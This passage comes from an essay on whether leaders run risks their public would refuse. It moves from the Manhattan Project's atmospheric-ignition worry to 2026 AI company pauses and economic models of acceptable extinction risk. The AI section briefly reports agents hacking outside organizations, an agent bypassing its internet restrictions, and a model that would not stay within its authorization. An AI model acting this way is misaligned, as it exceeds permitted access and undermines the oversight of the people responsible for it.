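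The physicists compared two rates and did not calculate a probability. Hot air would gain energy as nitrogen nuclei fused and lose energy as radiation escaped through the transparent atmosphere. If the loss was always greater than the gain, the reaction would die out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946. They assumed that nitrogen fused about as readily as the size of its nuclei would allow, and the losses still exceeded the gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, notes that the ratio of loss to gain fell to about 1.6 in the worst case, but at a temperature of tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb the physicists were considering could make the air.

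Bethe gave another reason for confidence in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, where he compared the bomb's surroundings with the inside of a star. In the sun, protons react with carbon so slowly that the carbon would last several million years, and reactions in the material around a bomb would be even less frequent.

These arguments turned out to be right, but in July 1945 they rested on theory. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, who had grown tired of the subject, later played down how much it had worried people. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first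 hydrogen bomb test, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

### A race without a rival

Rivalry with Germany explains why the project began and why it moved so fast, but not why the test went ahead. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the explosion of July 16, and Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* adds that the Germans had never been close to completing a bomb. In the story of the soil microbe, the test for rivalry was a guarantee that the competitor would wait. Germany's surrender gave the Americans about as good a guarantee as possible, and they still tested the bomb.

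Other pressures remained. The United States was still at war with Japan. *Over the Desert, A Nuclear Dawn*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that President Truman was about to meet Allied leaders, including Stalin, at Potsdam when he learned that the test had succeeded. The Soviet Union, a possible future rival, may therefore have replaced Germany. People who have spent three years and a fortune on a project are also reluctant to stop just before the end.

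The simplest explanation for the test is that most of the physicists involved did not think they were risking humanity's survival. Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind that morning and that he worried only about whether a part he had helped design would work. Someone who believes a test is safe doesn't need a rival or a taste for risk to go ahead with it. So the episode supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. Fear of a rival led cautious people to build something dangerous in a hurry, and by the time the rival was gone they had persuaded themselves that it was safe to use.

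In Germany, Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled and got no definite answer. In his memoirs, which Polborn quotes, Speer says Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility of ruling a planet that had turned into a star, and that this contributed to the decision not to pursue the bomb. If so, the risk of a shared catastrophe deterred a ruler who was reckless in almost every other way, even in the middle of a world war. But Speer was writing about 25 years after the war, and the Germans had more ordinary reasons to give up, above all the time and money a bomb would have taken.

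### What Castle Bravo says about the odds

The bomb test mentioned in the previous section was Castle Bravo, in which American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected one of them, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. Instead, it broke apart in the extreme conditions of the explosion and fed the reaction. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes the radioactive poisoning of several hundred people. It also counts three earlier American hydrogen explosions, so the designers had some experience.

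The mistake shows why a very small calculated probability deserves suspicion. Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a three in a million chance of destroying the world, but such calculations overlook something important once in a thousand times, and in those cases the true chance is 1 percent. The possibility of a mistake then adds ten in a million to the risk, more than three times the calculated figure. Anyone with a limit as strict as Compton's would have to pay more attention to how reliable the physicists are than to their answer.

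Polborn goes further and suggests that a realistic estimate of the danger in 1945 might have been 1 percent. That seems too high. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have eliminated the worst-case margin of 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb could produce. The designers of Castle Bravo were also trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the people who studied the atmosphere overestimated the danger on purpose, so their conclusion could still hold despite a similar error.

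Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain why the United States was testing such weapons, but the designers did not knowingly accept a larger explosion in order to win. Competition could still cause accidents like this one indirectly, if people in a hurry skip the experiments that would reveal their mistakes.

### AI companies in 2026

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) suggests that the bomb's history may be useful to people developing AI. AI companies are easier to study than the bomb's developers in one respect, because they publish rules for themselves and have to explain why they change them.

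The best evidence that rivalry affects AI developers' conduct is a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle dangerous AI systems. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

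Here a company makes its caution depend on a rival's position, almost exactly as the empirical claim predicts. If Anthropic were far enough ahead, the reason for abandoning the pause would disappear. The change also fits the careful-leader argument for racing. But a policy shows what a company is prepared to do, not what it has done. Competition is also a more respectable reason than profit to drop an expensive promise, so the wording can't prove that rivalry was the real motive.

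Anthropic's later conduct was more cautious than its new policy required. In July it disclosed that its AI systems had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests. On August 31, six months after giving up its pledge to pause, it announced in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its systems' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

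OpenAI paused more of its work, and more than once. In July, a large group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused for two weeks the training that prepared its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed at the highest level of cyberattack danger under its own rules. It withheld the most powerful hacking abilities from most users.

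On September 20, an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

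OpenAI paused while its competitors carried on. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and neither had promised OpenAI that it would wait. If the AI industry were a case of hypercompetition, OpenAI should not have stopped under those conditions. Its pauses are strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, in which rivalry leaves a leader no choice.

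These examples are weaker evidence against the milder claim that rivalry doesn't prevent a company from stopping after a scare but does affect how soon it starts again. The first pause lasted two weeks, and losing two weeks hurts a company less than losing a year.

### Other reasons to stop

Changed beliefs can explain much of this. Each pause came soon after the company's own systems had done something it had not authorized. A worrying field trial could have stopped the head of the microbe firm in the same way. The rivals in the AI industry were much the same in September as in June, but OpenAI had new evidence about its own systems.

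Legal exposure is harder to rule out. When an AI system breaks into another company, the victim can sue and the authorities can investigate. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, too late to have caused OpenAI's first pause, though it could have contributed to the second. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so OpenAI's lawyers, as well as its safety researchers, may have been telling it to slow down.

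The distinction matters because a lawsuit is a private setback, like the one in the £2 race. A company that stops to protect itself from damages might show much less restraint about a danger that would fall on everyone. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to a shared catastrophe, so we can't infer from them whether a company would stop to prevent one.

Public pressure was growing too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76 percent thought it needed regulation. He was writing in June, though, before the first of OpenAI's pauses. Hostility that builds over months can't easily explain why a company stops in a particular week, but it may have made the companies more afraid of the next accident, and so quicker to react when one came.

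Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for "pacing the frontier," which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators need not slow a company down much, and the parts of the plan that would slow it down depend on others joining in. This behavior fits a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to, but it also fits companies that want credit for caution without slowing down.

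AI companies' statements about the race are a poor guide to when they will hold back. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic launched a new model ten days after its chief executive called for restraint.

### The rival across the Pacific

Governments have cited rivalry as their reason more openly. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order under which companies could submit advanced AI models to federal agencies for review before releasing them. He postponed it and, according to Ferguson, told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that". In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models voluntarily 30 days before release.

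Even the first version of the order would have been voluntary, so it would have caused only a small delay. Trump was reluctant to accept even that because he wanted a lead over China. His remark fits the empirical claim better than anything the companies did that autumn. But rivalry was again not the only influence on the decision. His former adviser David Sacks had opposed the order, and politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons can always cite competition with China as a reason to oppose it.

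It is also unclear how much of a race there is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, American leaders are in roughly the position of Compton and Oppenheimer in 1942, who hurried because of a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Leaders will hurry if they believe a rival is racing, even when it isn't, so in this case better intelligence could reduce the danger without a treaty, provided that leaders were willing to believe it and had no other reasons to hurry.

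As of October 7, 2026, OpenAI's broad pause had lasted less than two weeks. The company had said that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It was still competing during the pause, and on October 6 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The pause will be harder to maintain if the safeguards take months to build and competitors pull ahead.

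## How large a catastrophic risk would the average person accept?

To say that leaders run risks their societies would refuse, we need some idea of what those societies would accept. Economists have tried to estimate this from the way people handle everyday dangers. They calculate a cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still take a given gamble. If success would bring only wealth, most of their calculations put an average American's cutoff between about 2 and 35 percent. If it would also double the length of life, the cutoff rises to between a quarter and two thirds. Pollsters have asked people about AI directly and have found growing doubts, but their polls do not measure a cutoff.

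### What a year of life is worth

The calculations begin with very small risks. If 10,000 workers each give up 1,000 dollars in wages for a safer job that cuts their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they give up 10 million dollars and can expect to avoid one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about that size when they set safety rules. The figure does not mean that anyone would sell her life for that amount.

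In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) converts this figure into the value of a year of life. A typical 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so 10 million dollars comes to 250,000 dollars a year. Average consumption in the United States is about 40,000 dollars a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years' consumption.

The utility formula in the first section compared levels of consumption with each other but not with death. Jones gives death a utility of zero and adds a constant to the formula so that a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 units. On this scale, a 1 percent rise in consumption adds about 0.01 units, whatever the value of θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

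### A bet on ten times the income

Suppose the average American is offered a single gamble. With probability p, everyone dies at once. Otherwise, everyone consumes ten times as much as today for the rest of their lives. If she declines, nothing changes.

When θ is 1, a year after success is worth 6 plus the natural logarithm of 10, or 8.30 units. She should accept if (1 − p) × 8.30 is more than 6, so her cutoff is 27.7 percent. When θ is 2, the utility of consuming c times today's average is 7 − 1/c. Success is then worth 6.9 units a year, and her cutoff is 13.0 percent. The same method gives these figures:

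| θ | Ten times the consumption | Unlimited consumption | Ten times the consumption, for someone already ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 100% | 21.7% |
| 1.5 | 18.6% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 0.08% |

Unlimited consumption hardly raises the cutoff when θ is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling. When θ is 2, a year can be worth at most 7 units, however much a person consumes, and the average American's year is already worth 6. When θ is 1, there is no ceiling, so she would accept any risk of death short of certainty for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature concentrates on values above 1.

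The last column concerns people such as successful founders. Their lives are already worth more to them, and another tenfold increase would add little, so their wealth alone should make them cautious. If the heads of AI companies are bolder than the public, then under this model the reason is probably not a greater need for money.

Poverty raises the cutoff. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a cutoff of 26.5 percent, twice the average American's. The typical person worldwide might therefore accept a larger risk than the typical American. But the formula also implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about 5,700 dollars a year, is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and would disagree, so Jones's figures are a poor guide outside rich countries.

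Another assumption behind the gamble is that everybody shares in the gains. A worker might expect the owners of AI companies to keep most of the money and her own consumption to rise by only half. If θ is 2, her cutoff is 5.3 percent. An investor who expects to become ten times richer could agree with her about the odds and have the same attitude to risk, but still disagree about whether to go ahead.

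These cutoffs come from the same arithmetic as the threshold W/(W + D) in the race between two states. With θ at 2, success adds 0.9 units and catastrophe takes away 6, so catastrophe is 6.7 times as bad as success is good. With θ at 3, it is about 12 times as bad. The ratio of 9 in that race lies between these two, so it is a reasonable guess for an ordinary American who cares about money, though a leader might value victory quite differently.

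### Why everyday choices cannot settle it

The range from 7.6 to 27.7 percent comes entirely from θ, and the evidence on small risks does little to narrow it. Turning the gamble around shows why. Here is how much the average American's consumption would have to rise before she accepted a given risk:

| Chance that everyone dies | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
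| 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | No rise is enough |
| 20% | 348% | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

At a risk of 1 percent, the three attitudes are almost impossible to tell apart. At 10 percent, one person would accept the risk in return for twice her present consumption, while another would refuse it no matter how much she was offered. Decisions about jobs and cars mostly involve risks far below 1 percent. We can use them to estimate roughly what a year of life is worth, but the lower rows of the table depend on assuming that people would treat a large chance of death as a formula for gambles with money predicts.

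### Getting rich anyway

The single gamble leaves out the growth that people would enjoy without it. In his main model, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and that 1 percent of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10 percent or, in an extreme case called a singularity, delivers unlimited consumption immediately. In either case there is a single chance, at the start, that everyone dies. Jones also considers an AI that halves the ordinary death rate. His cutoffs are:

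| θ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With θ at 2, the cutoff for unlimited consumption is half what it was in the single gamble. People who refuse the gamble still get richer and approach the same ceiling over time, so the singularity only gets them there sooner.

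Jones also asks how long a society should keep running an AI that raises growth to 10 percent but adds a fixed chance of extinction each year. The rule is to continue while the growth is worth more than the lives at risk. At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gained. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and at this level of risk they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption.

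With θ at 1, this happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33 percent. With θ at 2, it happens after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and the gain is only 10 percent, so nobody should start. Jones says he made these two risks up. They are useful mainly because they show that people who disagree about whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 percent can also disagree about whether to build the technology at all.

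### The promise of a longer life

When θ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk much more than any amount of money does. The utility from extra consumption has an upper limit, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. If success doubles the years a person has left and changes nothing else, she should accept any risk below 50 percent, whatever θ is and whether she is rich or poor. A billionaire with little use for more money may therefore still have a strong reason to take the risk.

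Jones's cutoffs are lower than 50 percent because his model gives less weight to later years. With this discounting, halving the death rate adds a third to the value of the future instead of doubling it. That alone would justify a risk of up to 25 percent, and the extra consumption accounts for the rest.

The cutoff also depends on how many years a person has left. Suppose success would let everyone live to 160 instead of 80, and that people care only about themselves and value every year equally. A 20-year-old would have 140 years left instead of 60, so her cutoff would be 57 percent. A 40-year-old's would be 67 percent and a 70-year-old's 89 percent. If the 70-year-old instead cared as much about a ten-year-old grandchild as about herself, her cutoff would fall to 67 percent, because the child has many more years to lose.

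These figures complicate the claim that the public would refuse the risks its leaders are taking. The heads of AI companies have mentioned a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, approximately. In Jones's main model with θ at 2, an average person who expected only faster growth would refuse those odds, since her cutoff is 4.9 percent. If she also expected AI to halve the death rate, she would accept them. Disputes about whether a gamble on AI is reckless may therefore depend on whether people believe AI will deliver the promised medical benefits.

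The halving of the death rate is an assumption, although Jones expects that an AI able to speed up growth this much would also reduce mortality, and he points to its use in drug discovery. If a 40-year-old thought a successful AI had only a one in ten chance of doubling her remaining years, with no other benefit, her cutoff would be 9 percent instead of 50. The calculation also treats refusal as final. If researchers could make the technology safer within ten years, a person who refused today might still get most of the extra life later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling.

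Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives much more weight to later years, the cutoff for unlimited consumption with θ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. Ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so they would gain little from AI but could lose everything. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. This is partly because Jones adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born, and longer lives mean more people are alive at any time. An ordinary person might well not value a larger population that highly.

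### A cutoff of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result with a similar model. In their preferred case, θ is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and a planner deciding for humanity discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. This cutoff rises to 45 percent if θ is 1 and falls to about one in 90,000 if θ is 2.

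Risk aversion explains only part of the drop. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, rather than calibrating their formula to the value of a statistical life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or about 17 million dollars at Jones's figure for average consumption. Jones himself derives a value of 250,000 dollars from safety policy, or six years' consumption. Using his value in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

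The lower figure is therefore weak evidence of what an average person would accept, because people who valued a year of life at 17 million dollars would hardly ever drive to work. Jones's figure is also flawed, because it comes from small risks, but at least it reflects choices people have made.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how long certain extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept it, if AI made people rich in the meantime. In the preferred case, the answer is at least 196 years. The planner accepts this but refuses a 1 percent chance of extinction today because, at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything that happens after 196 years makes up about 0.28 percent of the total value of the future. Many people would object to a bargain that guaranteed the end of humanity within eight generations, even if they did not expect to be alive when it happened. If so, a discount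 rate of 3 percent does not describe how they think about extinction.

### What people would pay to reduce the risk

The calculations so far are about whether to take a gamble. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

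How much a society should spend on reducing the risk depends on how effectively the spending reduces it. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade if only people alive today count, or 29.5 percent if they also value one future generation of the same size.

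Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. This is one of the few cases where a whole society visibly gave up income to avoid a shared danger. But people stayed at home partly because their governments told them to, and Jones doubts that anyone can say 4 percent was the right amount.

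Growiec and Prettner's figures are even larger. With θ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of it delays reaching any given standard of living by about seven years. Most people would probably accept a seven-year delay in becoming very rich if it removed a 10 percent chance of dying first.

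A person with a high cutoff may still be willing to pay for safety. The average American with a θ of 2, for example, would take a 10 percent risk in return for ten times her present consumption, but would also pay a great deal to reduce that risk to 5 percent. People may therefore go along with AI development and still be unhappy with how little their leaders spend on making it safe.

### One's own death and everyone's

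All of these models treat extinction as many individual deaths at once. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. Jones says that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this feeling could lower the cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why people might view their own death and human extinction differently. Someone who cares only about herself has no reason to distinguish the two. Someone who also cares about her descendants can think of her children as a kind of insurance, since they will probably go on living if she dies, but extinction would kill them too. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year, and humanity has a separate 0.1 percent chance of dying out. A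 selfish person discounts next year by about 1.1 percent. A person who thinks of her family as a continuing line, in which new members replace those who die, discounts it by only the 0.1 percent risk of extinction.

Evolution may have encouraged the same distinction. Growiec and Prettner cite an argument by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that natural selection should make us more averse to shared risks than to equal risks that strike people separately. If each member of a tribe has a separate 10 percent chance of dying young, the survivors in each generation can make up the losses by having more children, and the tribe may last indefinitely. If a tribe instead has a 10 percent chance in every generation of losing all its members together, its chance of lasting 50 generations is about 0.5 percent. The average death rate is the same in both tribes, but we are much more likely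 to descend from the first.

This argument is about what evolution should have produced, and people's actual choices do not clearly support it. The disease problem that researchers put to politicians and citizens tests it on a small scale. Both programs would leave 400 of the 600 people dead on average, but only the gamble carried a risk that all 600 would die. People who especially disliked losing everyone should have avoided the gamble, but 54 percent of the citizens chose it, averaged over the two wordings. Still, the rest of humanity would survive those 600 deaths, and people may feel differently about a disaster that leaves nobody alive.

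Concern for others does not necessarily lower the cutoff, either. If a woman cares about a thousand other people as much as about herself, the gamble risks a thousand more lives but also offers a thousand more people ten times their present consumption. The gains and losses grow in proportion, so her cutoff stays at 13.0 percent. It falls only if she values something that catastrophe would destroy and success would not improve, such as the continuation of humanity or the survival of its art and history. If that mattered to her as much as her own life, it would add 6 units to the value of both refusing the gamble and winning it, and her cutoff would be 7.0 percent. If it mattered ten times as much as her own life, her cutoff would be 1.3 percent.

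*The Paradox of Doom* argues that people who come to believe extinction is likely may care less about the future, since they no longer expect to see it, and so may be less willing to invest in preventing the disaster. In the example above, raising the yearly risk from 0.1 to 1.1 percent would make the family-minded person discount the future about eleven times as heavily. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to work, because these would also restore their faith in the future. The argument therefore applies mainly to people who think nothing can be done. It is based on a model, and the paper offers no evidence that frightened people behave this way.

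### What people say about the odds

Surveys can avoid some of these assumptions by asking people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In June 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer, adjusted to match the national population, was 26 percent. The median was 15 percent, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people would give exactly zero.

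A journalist could report any of these figures as the public's view. The average is high because a minority gave very large numbers. Rethink Priorities itself advises against summarizing such answers in a single figure.

The form of the question also has a large effect. In April, the same organization asked about extinction using words instead of percentages, and estimated that 66 percent of Americans thought it "not at all likely". Few people would describe a 15 percent chance that way. Public opinion probably did not change that much in two months, since the share who worried about AI in daily life barely moved. Many people probably have no number in mind until a pollster asks for one.

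These answers show how likely people think a catastrophe is, not their cutoffs, meaning how likely it would have to be before they refused the risk. Suppose every American had the same attitude to risk and a cutoff of 13 percent. The half who put the chance at 15 percent or more would want to stop, and those who answered 1 percent would want to go on. An observer who saw only the vote might conclude that the two sides had different attitudes to risk, when they disagreed only about the odds.

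### Wanting AI to slow down

Other surveys ask about the speed of AI development. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 400 registered American voters with 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups judged 18 possible harms, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilization, and said whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at its present pace or speed up. The voters thought the harms more likely and more severe than the researchers did, and were more inclined to want a slower pace.

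The last result makes the preference for a slower pace hard to interpret, because the voters may be less tolerant of risk than the researchers, or equally tolerant but more worried. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not claim to know which group judges the dangers better. They note that researchers have a professional interest in playing down risks they may be causing, and that vivid subjects such as terrorism may lead voters to exaggerate the dangers.

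Even if we knew what people believed about the odds, we could not infer their cutoff from a wish to slow down. Suppose a woman has 40 years to live, a θ of 2 and a cutoff of 13.0 percent for the tenfold gamble. If the risk is 10 percent today and she must choose now or never, she would accept, because going ahead gives her an expected 248 units over her lifetime and refusing gives her 240. But if ten years of research would cut the risk to 5 percent, waiting would give her an expected 257. She would then tell a pollster that she wants to slow down, even though she would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction if she could not wait.

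People can also want less AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. For *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jones (2026) has surveyed 11 American adults every day since April 2024, and he had 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. He asks how much they agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and invites them to explain. The odds that an explanation mentions water or electricity have multiplied by about 6.5 each year. A few people wrote that they had already lost work as writers or artists to AI.

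On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30, after rising slightly until about April 2025. Republicans have been more favorable than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. If he is right, people's attitudes to risk would not explain all of their support.

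### Do cautious people oppose AI?

The same survey contains the most direct evidence on attitudes to risk. Respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with 0.2 points more support for AI. Someone at the top of the risk scale would on average be about 2 points more favorable than someone at the bottom, which is a large difference because the support scale has a range of 6. People who described themselves as completely unwilling to take risks were on average undecided about AI, not opposed to it.

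This is roughly what we would expect if people see AI as a gamble and their attitude to risk affects whether they like it. The politicians in the German study rated themselves 1.6 points higher than the public on a similar scale. If the American pattern held for them, their support for AI would be about 0.3 points higher than the public's, a little over half the decline that Jason Jones recorded over two years. Even a fairly large difference between leaders and voters in willingness to take risks would thus explain only a modest difference over AI.

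The link has other possible explanations. Men supported AI more than women did, by 1.34 to 0.67, and men tend to be more willing to take risks, so some other difference between men and women may explain part of the link. People who are more willing to take risks may also think AI is less dangerous. Jones did not ask respondents how dangerous they thought AI was, so he cannot separate their attitudes to risk from their beliefs about the danger. His respondents also came from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country.

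### The missing benefits

Defenders of rapid development can object that polls about danger leave out what people would gain. Someone asked about extinction isn't told that she might earn ten times her present income or live another 40 years, and an answer that ignores those gains tells us little about which gambles she would take. In Charles Jones's model with θ at 2, adding longer lives to faster growth raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent.

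The objection has some force, but it doesn't show that people would be more supportive if they heard the whole case. A fair description would have to cover how likely the benefits were, who would receive them and whether they could come later at less risk. It would also have to cover what a rival would do in the meantime, since people might accept a risk to avoid defeat that they would refuse to take to become richer. Respondents also already have some idea of the benefits. Many of those who explained their answers to Jason Jones mentioned AI's usefulness or its ability to solve problems, and support still fell.

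None of these three surveys asked respondents for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a stated benefit. A survey could do this by offering the same benefit at risks of, say, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent and recording the highest risk each person accepted. Half the respondents could consider a risk of their own death and the other half an equal risk of everyone's death, to test whether people treat extinction as worse than their own death. Asking respondents separately how likely they think a catastrophe is would distinguish their beliefs about the risk from their willingness to accept it.

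The answers might still be unreliable, because few people have practice choosing between a 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The order of the questions could affect the answers as much as the wording did in the disease problem. Respondents who would accept no risk at all might think that no one has the right to gamble with other people's lives, and a pollster who recorded their answer as zero would misread this moral objection as a judgment about the odds.

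## Should the risk attitudes of those affected decide?

Even with a perfect survey of people's cutoffs, a leader would still have to decide whether to follow them. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone who takes a risk on other people's behalf should use those people's attitude to risk instead of her own, and should choose very cautiously if she doesn't know it. Buchak starts from the claim that a reasonable individual may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows.

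### Caution that expected utility leaves out

In the models of the previous section, people avoid risks to their income because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Buchak describes a different kind of caution. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She is certain to see 49 at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve offers 50 on average, so she should choose it according to expected utility theory, but it seems sensible to prefer the certain 49.

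Buchak accounts for this with a function r, which sets how much weight a person gives to better outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, she takes the value of the worse one and adds the difference between the two, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of the better outcome. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50 percent chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 25 percent, and the second reserve is worth 25 species. With more outcomes, she starts with the value of the worst and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

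Suppose success is worth 2, failure 0 and the status quo 1. If the chance of failure is p, the gamble is worth 2 × r(1 − p), and a person should accept it when this is at least 1. Under expected utility, she accepts a chance of failure of up to 50 percent. With r(x) = x², she needs (1 − p)² to be at least one half, so her limit is 29.3 percent. Other attitudes give other limits:

| Attitude to risk | r(x) | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
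|---|---|---|
| Fond of risk | √x | 75% |
| Neutral | x | 50% |
| Moderately cautious | x^1.5 | 37.0% |
| Cautious | x² | 29.3% |
| Very cautious | x^2.5 | 24.2% |

These five people agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes is reasonable, because everyone has to balance prudence against the chance of something much better, and no argument shows that one balance is correct. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which is close to the last row. But she thinks it would be unreasonable to look only at the worst outcome.

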